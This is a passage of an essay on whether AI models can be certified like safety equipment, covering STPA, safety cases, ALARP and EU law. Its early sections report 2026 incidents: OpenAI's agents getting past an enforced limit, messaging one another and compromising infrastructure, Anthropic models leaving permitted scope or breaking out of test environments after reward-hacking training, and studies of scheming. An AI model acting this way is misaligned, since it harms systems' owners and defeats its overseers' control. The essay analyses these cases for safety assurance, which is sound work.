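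Anthropic also wants testers to verify the barriers before each test and to run a monitor that ends the test if the model leaves the permitted scope. A hospital could do the same with an agent on its network.

OpenAI did enforce its limit, but the agents got past it. This matters for ISO/IEC's level D, where engineers must separate a model from a safety function so that the model has no effect on that function. If the model is an agent, they must show that the separation would hold even if the agent looked for ways through it. A pressure trip with its own sensor, wiring and valve, and no network connection, can probably meet that standard, but a rule in a shared server's software may not.

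The messages between OpenAI's agents also create a problem for testing. A developer can run a thousand copies of a model at once to collect evidence faster, but the usual calculation is valid only if no run affects another. If the copies can exchange discoveries, one failure may spread to hundreds of runs, and the tester can no longer count the runs as separate trials.

These cases are poor evidence of how often a model would stray from its task in ordinary work. The models were told to break into computers, in tests that rewarded persistence and lacked safeguards found in the versions paying customers use. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

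That is encouraging, but an assessor needs to know how often an agent still leaves its scope, as well as how much those measures help. To use invented figures, suppose an agent leaves its scope in one task out of ten without the measures and one out of 1,000 with them. If it handles 1,000 tasks a day, it will still leave its scope about once a day.

Anthropic's count is just as hard to apply elsewhere. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which would fall within the SIL 4 band if each run were a demand on a safety function. But four of the six runs came from the same exercise, and the mix of exercises doesn't match any customer's use. So the figure doesn't support a SIL 4 claim for Claude or a prediction that one hospital task in 23,500 will end in a break-in.

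Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later it also named two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Such recklessness could cause trouble in a hospital or a power station, though the evidence for it comes from hacking exercises.

### Teaching an agent to stop

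The trip closes its valve when the pressure gets too high, but OpenAI's agents had no equivalent response to a task they couldn't complete. OpenAI says it is now expanding training that rewards models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also building training exercises in which models must keep to their original task and permissions even after they find exposed passwords or other agents try to persuade them not to.

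An engineer can write a requirement that the agent stop and report if it can't finish a task within its permissions. A tester can check this without knowing everything the agent will be used for, by setting tasks that can't be done within those permissions and leaving forbidden shortcuts available. As with Russell's list of prohibitions, a failed test would be stronger evidence than a passed one, because an agent that passes could still break the requirement in a situation nobody tested.

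Anthropic asks testers to confirm beforehand that each exercise has a solution, since agents often look for workarounds when a task is impossible. A hospital can't guarantee that every request can be fulfilled, because somebody will eventually ask the agent for a patient record that doesn't exist.

### A hazard analysis for an agent

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson helped develop, is a system safety method for finding hazards like these. Engineers in aviation, rail and carmaking already use it. The analyst doesn't start by looking for broken parts, because a system can become unsafe even when every part does what its designer intended.

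*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA in four stages to a scenario that other researchers had published. In the scenario, an AI company lets an agent of unknown trustworthiness do research on its internal systems and worries that the agent will send confidential code to outsiders.

1. **Losses and hazards.** The analyst lists the outcomes that the people concerned refuse to accept, and the conditions that could lead to them. Mylius started with six losses and 18 hazards, then followed one of each. Turning the hazard round gives a constraint, that the agent must not send sensitive data outside.
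2. **The control structure.** The analyst draws a diagram of who can give orders to whom and what information comes back. It includes people, teams and ordinary programs as well as models.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each order, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if somebody fails to give it, gives it when they shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it in force for the wrong length of time. A team that can shut the agent down might not do so during a leak, might do so for no reason, might act too late, or might leave the agent off for longer than necessary.
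4. **Causes.** The analyst asks why each of these could happen and writes safety requirements to prevent it.

Mylius found technical, human, organisational and operational causes that the published safety case for the scenario hadn't made explicit. That safety case was a sketch that didn't aim to be exhaustive, which weakens the finding as evidence for STPA. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. Ordinary software provides some further evidence. Two Google engineers who worked part-time on an STPA pilot for five months found defects that, if discovered earlier, would probably have been fixed in time to prevent at least four major incidents.

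The OpenAI case included the sort of problem that STPA looks for. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't understand what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. A control structure diagram should show a line from the people who see a warning to the people who can stop the agents, and an analyst would have a good chance of noticing that it was missing.

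This is easy to say in hindsight, but nobody had designed the channel the agents used to exchange messages, so an analyst working from OpenAI's plans might well have left it off the diagram. STPA also produces no failure rates, so an assessor couldn't use it alone to show that an agent meets a SIL.

Mylius recommends that AI companies try STPA on one threat, with one or two people and accurate information about a real system, and track what it costs. The published scenario already gives the agent a setting and a rough job, "research", but not a fixed list of tasks. STPA can apparently be applied to a vaguely defined use, but the analyst still needs to know what the agent is connected to and who can stop it.

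### Safety cases that start too late

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed for frontier models. In most of these, the developer argues that a finished model is safe to deploy because they tested it and found nothing unacceptable. In other industries, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues point out that people trust an aircraft because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash in testing.

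Events in 2026 support this criticism. OpenAI found that during a training run used to produce the main model in the Hugging Face attack, agents increasingly probed systems they were meant to leave alone, and that the training reinforced this. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree. A safety case that begins with the finished model is likely to leave out causes like these.

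Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative whose top-level claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They develop the argument for two hazardous events. The first is that the model can help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing different aims. For each, the developer must provide evidence of controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

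To reduce weapons risks, the developer might start by filtering the training data, since the model gets its knowledge there. The data is too large for anyone to remove every relevant passage, so the developer also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. That training is imperfect too, so the developer also teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Some risk remains, and a named "risk owner" must either accept it or pay for further measures. Outsiders can see from the record what the developer tried and in what order.

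Feakins and colleagues also suggest that the capability and safety levels AI companies set for themselves could serve as an equivalent of SILs, if industry standards backed them. They cite an experiment by OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research in which a training method reduced scheming (the covert pursuit of other aims) from over 10% to under 1%.

That happens to be close to the lower end of SIL 1, where a safety function must reduce risk at least tenfold. The comparison is limited because the percentages come from tests designed to provoke scheming, and models now often distinguish tests from real use.

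Extinction is harder to fit into a risk assessment. Feakins and colleagues note that its severity seems infinite, so even a tiny probability would give an infinite risk. They propose handling this with the ALARP principle, which lets a developer stop adding safety measures once they would cost grossly more than they are worth. But if the harm is infinite, no finite cost is too high. The principle therefore works only if somebody first puts a finite value on the harm, and Feakins and colleagues don't propose one.

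### Is this established practice?

The tools are established. STPA has a long record outside AI, and Feakins and colleagues use a standard notation for safety arguments that had been used for three-quarters of British military aircraft, according to a 2014 estimate. They also follow the usual order of work, from hazards to controls to the remaining risk.

The use of safety cases for general-purpose models is much newer. A safety case normally covers a given use in a given setting, but the top-level claim that Feakins and colleagues propose specifies neither. They name two hazards instead, weapons and deception. This is a sensible way to start, but the finished argument would cover only those hazards and not, for example, the risk that the model misreads a prescription.

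Feakins and colleagues base their illustration on existing research rather than a real product. No industry standard yet specifies which safety requirements a frontier developer should derive, which they consider a serious difficulty. They also expect many quantitative methods, including mathematical proof, to struggle.

Safety engineers haven't settled which of their existing methods to apply to AI. McDermid and colleagues see merit in having a hostile team write a "risk case" against the developer's safety case, so that a regulator can read both. Feakins and colleagues, including Habli, who also co-wrote the McDermid paper, object that Britain's Ministry of Defence, among others, has already considered risk cases and rejected them.

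Even so, this work weakens the claim that a ban is the only option. An assessor who can't define a general-purpose model's function can still ask what its developer has done about a named hazard, and can judge the answer inadequate. An honest safety argument might lead to a decision not to release some models, but only after someone had examined them. Critics who want a ban now can reply that nobody has yet completed such an argument to an engineer's standard, which appears to be true, and that the models are already on sale.

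It also matters who accepts the remaining risk. At the chemical plant, the owner accepts it, overseen by a safety regulator. In the scheme that Feakins and colleagues describe, the risk owner for a frontier model would normally be its developer, while most of the people exposed to a weapon or a runaway agent would have no connection with the company.

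## Whether the law makes certification a condition of deployment

A frontier developer can accept a risk on behalf of strangers because, in most places, no law requires it to get approval first. In the seven-step argument, nobody may deploy a model that nobody can certify. Existing law has this rule in a few sectors, but there the approval is for a product with a stated use.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

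IEC 61508 is a voluntary standard, so a company that ignores it doesn't break the law merely by doing so. The standard carries weight when, for example, a regulator accepts it as evidence of good practice or an oil company writes "SIL 2" into its contract for a pressure trip. A contract can require certification even where the law doesn't, and a supplier without the certificate then doesn't get paid.

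In Britain, IEC 61508 has force mostly through the regulator. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", a test engineers know as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The test dates back to a 1949 case about a coal mine, in which the Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh each risk against the cost and trouble of reducing it, and may stop only when the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. In a prosecution, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

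Suppose, with invented figures, that a better trip would cut the chance of a rupture from one in 5,000 a year to one in 10,000. It would last 20 years, and a rupture would kill five people. The better trip would then prevent

0.0001 × 20 × 5 = 0.01 deaths.

If preventing a death is worth £2 million and "grossly out of proportion" means ten times the benefit, the owner must buy the trip unless it costs more than £200,000.

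This calculation does not depend on a certificate. Following IEC 61508 is the accepted route, but as Ladkin notes, the courts are the final arbiters, so an owner could defend an uncertified model in court with other evidence. Few owners would want to, because they would probably be doing so after an accident and would bear the burden of proof.

ALARP can also be a reason to deploy a model. If, for a few thousand pounds and without changing the trip, a language model could read operators' shift notes and spot signs of a blocked outlet, the owner might have to justify refusing to install it.

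US federal rules similarly require chemical plants to follow "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", and the workplace safety regulator has accepted the process industry's functional safety standard as one of these.

EU product law gives standards a more formal role. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, explain that companies needn't follow the standards that the European standards bodies adopt, but those that do get a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Sometimes the European Commission writes the technical rules itself. For HIV tests, for example, it has set how many experiments the maker must run, who should administer the test and what score it must reach. Pouget and Zuhdi found nothing nearly as concrete for AI.

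### General-purpose models under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets separate duties for general-purpose models and AI systems. These duties can fall on different companies, according to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS.

The EU AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to obtain a certificate or the European Commission's permission before release. Since August 2025, they have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

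The Commission's powers mostly apply after a model is on the market. It has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2026, and it can require them to restrict or withdraw a model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026.

There is no standard for general-purpose AI models to meet. The European Commission had not requested one as of October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date. The Commission points developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code doesn't give them the presumption of conformity that following a standard would.

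### High-risk systems

The EU AI Act's stricter rules apply to "high-risk" systems. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* puts most AI in the minimal-risk tier. Using AI to fix a spreadsheet formula, for example, requires no approval.

A system can be high-risk under the Act if it is a product that EU safety law already covers, or a safety component of one, and the product needs assessment by a third party. It can also be high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, border control and protecting the supply of gas or water.

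Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data and accuracy. For products, this involves a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority. For nearly all the uses in Annex III, providers do the assessment themselves. A company could therefore sell an AI component that protects a gas network based only on its own declaration, which safety engineers would not call certification.

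The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these rules. They now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. One reason for the delay is that the standards are late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only the standard on quality management had appeared. On 20 November 2026, Legal 500 gave the same dates and warned companies not to expect a further extension, because the dates are fixed regardless of when the standards are ready.

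The Act does not apply to high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date until their design changes significantly. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to sell early and then freeze the model, and safety engineers would welcome the freeze for other reasons. Replacing the model probably counts as a significant change, so a product would soon lose the exemption if the model's supplier retires each version after six months.

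### Stating the intended purpose

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider gives in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a language model's maker could not avoid the rules just by stating no particular purpose. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

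A clause in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising contradicted it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and thinks it may set a high bar for their providers. The guidelines were still a draft when consultation closed in June 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

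Adding a human supervisor or splitting a job among several agents would not change a system's classification, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary of the draft. The Commission would assess the agents together if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose.

The draft also classifies safety components differently from IEC 61508. Under the standard, the reactor's owner could leave the model that controls the feed uncertified and rely on the trip. According to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, the draft treats a part of a regulated product as a safety component if the part's malfunction could endanger people, even if nobody designed it for safety. If the reactor is such a product, the feed controller might need a conformity assessment under the Act although it needs no SIL. For gas, water and other infrastructure in Annex III, the Commission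 counts only components that directly protect the infrastructure.

### Putting a general model to a high-risk use

Suppose a software company turns another company's chatbot into a dose checker and sells it to hospitals. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, but must provide technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing.

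This would help with several of the gaps an assessor would find in a dose checker. But the chatbot's provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Under the draft guidelines, the same statement also keeps the chatbot from counting as high-risk, if the provider repeats it consistently. Providers therefore have two reasons to exclude critical uses, and a company that puts the chatbot to such a use anyway takes on all the duties without the provider's help.

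If the company buys access to the bare model instead, it is the provider of a new system. The model's supplier must then agree in writing with the company on what information and access it will give. The rule has no exception for suppliers who exclude high-risk uses, though a supplier can presumably refuse to sell.

How much the company alters the model affects who has the duties for general-purpose models. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, rank the ways of adapting a model from writing a prompt, through linking it to a set of documents, to retraining it on new data. A company that only writes a prompt and links the model to a drug list barely alters it, so the duties for general-purpose models stay with the original developer. The company has still changed the model's purpose, so it has the full duties for the high-risk system. Hacker and Holweg propose that the developer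 test the base model on standard benchmarks and that the company test its adapted version in the setting where people will use it. Keeping a copy of the base model also lets testers work out whether the base model or the adaptation caused a fault.

### Why intended purpose fits general-purpose models badly

In *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, Boine and Rolnick (2023) trace the concept of intended purpose to the law on product safety and consumer sales, where it works well. For example, a manufacturer of geotextiles, the permeable fabrics builders use to reinforce or drain the ground, follows one standard if the fabric is for roads and another if it is for dams. A French court once cancelled the sale of a pony that was two centimetres taller than advertised because the buyer wanted it for competitions with a height limit, though it may have been suitable for other uses.

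Boine and Rolnick argue that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems assume that the provider decides a system's purpose before building it. The provider must reduce risks through design, reach a suitable level of accuracy, and use data with the right statistical properties for the people concerned. A geotextile maker can satisfy both of its standards, but the developer of a language model doesn't know which uses to prepare for. Preparing for all of them would take different data and methods for each, which defeats the point of a general model.

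The organisation that later chooses a use for the system knows the purpose but didn't design the system. Boine and Rolnick expected such organisations to either break the rules, keep general-purpose systems out of high-risk settings, or comply. They thought compliance unlikely for schools, courts and emergency services, because it would require the training data, detailed information about the model and usually the means to retrain it.

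They were writing about drafts of the Act, long before the 2026 amendments. A company that gets the documentation and test access now described in Article 25 is in a much better position than the companies they had in mind. Their objection about data is less outdated, because the company selling the dose checker may still be unable to show that the model's training data suits the patients on a given ward.

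EU lawmakers have almost reversed their view of general-purpose AI systems. In 2021 the Council proposed an amendment saying that such a system should not count as having an intended purpose. Under the Commission's 2026 draft, a provider that rules out no uses may be treated as intending every high-risk use it could reasonably foresee. This closes the legal gap, but it still doesn't give an assessor the operational design domain (ODD) or list of hazards needed for an engineering assessment.

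The EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. In *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, Khutsishvili (2025) argues that nobody can assign those probabilities for foundation models, so the assessments may give regulators false confidence. This is a good reason to distrust an assessment of a bare model, but a much weaker reason to distrust an assessment of a frozen dose checker that a hospital has tested on its own records.

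### Medical devices

EU law has required approval before sale for many medical devices since well before the AI Act. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. General-purpose software is not a device, even when used in a hospital.

A public chatbot with no stated medical purpose therefore falls outside the regulation, even if many people ask it about their medicines. If the same company sold the same model as a symptom checker, the product would be a medical device. Software that informs decisions about treatment needs a notified body's approval, and is in the highest risk class if a wrong decision could kill someone. The dose checker would probably be in that class.

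A hospital that builds the dose checker for its own patients may not need a notified body, because the regulation exempts devices that a health institution makes and uses itself if no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The hospital still has to meet the general safety requirements and document how it did so. The exemption leaves a large gap, because a hospital is less likely than a device company to employ people who know how to test a language model.

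The more common objection concerns chatbots that give medical advice. Stephen Gilbert and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 that these should need approval as medical devices. In 2025, Gary Weissman and colleagues reported in *npj Digital Medicine* that general-purpose models readily gave the kind of advice that would make software a medical device under American rules, even when instructed not to. A patient gets the same answer however the supplier describes the product, so it seems odd that whether anybody checks the answer should depend on that description.

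If actual use determined what counts as a medical device, search engines and encyclopaedias would be medical devices too. Regulators can at least read a manufacturer's stated intent. A compromise would be to look at how the product behaves, since a chatbot that asks follow-up questions and then names a drug and a dose does something an encyclopaedia doesn't. The Commission's draft on broadly marketed systems partly takes this approach, but only for the AI Act. The medical regulation has its own definition of a device, so the draft probably wouldn't make a chatbot a medical device.

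### Machinery

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but a few categories always need third-party assessment. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, such as a learned system that stops a saw when it detects a hand. If a machine has such a system built in, a third party must assess that system.

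A manufacturer would probably gain little by arguing that a frozen model doesn't evolve and so isn't on the list. Even if the argument succeeded, the manufacturer could assess its own safety logic only if it followed harmonised standards that cover the requirements, and no such standard yet covers a language model.

The regulation also requires that a self-evolving control system never make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". This is close to a legal requirement for an operational design domain (ODD), and the limits have to hold in practice, unlike the declared limits in the 2026 hacking tests. A manufacturer could comply by putting mechanical stops on a robot arm and letting a language model choose the movements between them, but could not comply with a robot that is supposed to do whatever the customer asks.

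Accounts differ on whether the AI Act's high-risk rules will also apply directly to machines. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* describes a political deal in May 2026 that spares machines double regulation, while National Law Review still lists machinery with medical devices among the products affected. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the final regulation amended both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, which fits AI Law Wiki's account better.

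### Aviation

Aviation comes closest to banning the use of anything that can't be certified. An airline can't fly passengers in an aircraft whose design no authority has approved, and that approval covers its flight-control software. The AI Act mostly leaves this to aviation law, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*.

Even here, the law requires a certificate without requiring manufacturers to follow a particular standard. Regulators accept the software standard DO-178C as one way to show that software is safe enough, but a manufacturer may propose an alternative. For learned components, the question is whether anyone has an alternative that a regulator would accept.

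The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. It proposes starting with low-risk uses and moving to higher-risk ones as experience grows. In November 2025 the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first detailed requirements for trustworthy AI, which cover systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not systems that act alone. EASA's earlier guidance expects applicants to define an operational design domain (ODD) for each learned component.

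In aviation, a small neural network that recognises a runway for the pilot could plausibly be certified. A general-purpose model in the flight controls currently has no route to certification, so it is in effect barred, although no rule names language models. An airline can still use the same model to answer passengers' letters without an aviation regulator's approval.

### Auditing the developer

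Some lawmakers have looked for ways to supervise general-purpose models regardless of how they are used, such as by examining the company. Under Illinois's SB 315, outsiders audit the developer, but nobody certifies the product. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill requiring yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it. The law California adopted the next year requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, though it doesn't require an audit.

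The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models similarly focuses on the developer's organisation. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the developer must decide who oversees risk, who owns each risk, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is being done properly. It must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Such a rule addresses the kind of missed warning that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

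An auditor can check whether a developer has kept its commitments without needing an ODD. If the developer has promised to test every model for help with biological weapons, the auditor can ask for the test records, find out who approved the release and check whether anybody overruled the testers. These checks work even for a model with many different uses, so steps 1 to 3 of the argument don't count against auditing.

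For the same reason, an audit is weak evidence that the model is safe. A developer with a weak framework could follow it fully, pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. A hospital also could not rely on the audit to show that the model reads handwriting well. Audits are most useful alongside approval of particular uses, because they cover the part of the developer's work that a hospital or a notified body would rarely see.

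### The demand in each regime

| Regime | Required before deployment | Model with no stated use | Same model in a stated critical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| British workplace law | Risk reduced to ALARP | Outside, unless it creates a risk at work | Admitted if the owner can justify it |
| EU AI Act, rules for models | Documentation; risk evaluation for the most capable | Admitted without approval | Rules for systems also apply |
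| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Conformity assessment, often by the provider itself | High-risk under the draft unless the provider excludes such uses | Admitted after assessment |
| EU medical devices | A notified body's approval for most software that informs treatment | Outside | Admitted after approval |
| EU machinery | Third-party assessment of learned safety functions | Outside | Admitted for a defined task |
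| Aviation | The regulator's approval of the design | Outside | In effect barred from flight controls for now |
| Developer audits | Nothing about the product; auditors examine the company | Admitted | No finding on the use |

None of these regimes requires the model itself to be certified before release. Step 4 depends on such a requirement, and Russell's proposal would impose roughly that. British workplace law requires a justification, aviation rules require approval of a design, and the EU's model rules require documentation and risk management from the developer. The EU's medical and machinery rules come closest to what Ladkin and Khlaaf asked for, since they require independent assessment of a product for a stated critical purpose.

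Ladkin's version of the demand is therefore already law, or nearly so, in the sectors where engineers have worried about safety longest. Legal requirements are weakest where people use a chatbot directly. A company selling a dose checker to hospitals needs a notified body to assess it, but a nurse who types the same prescription into a public chatbot may be relying on a model that nobody has assessed for that use.
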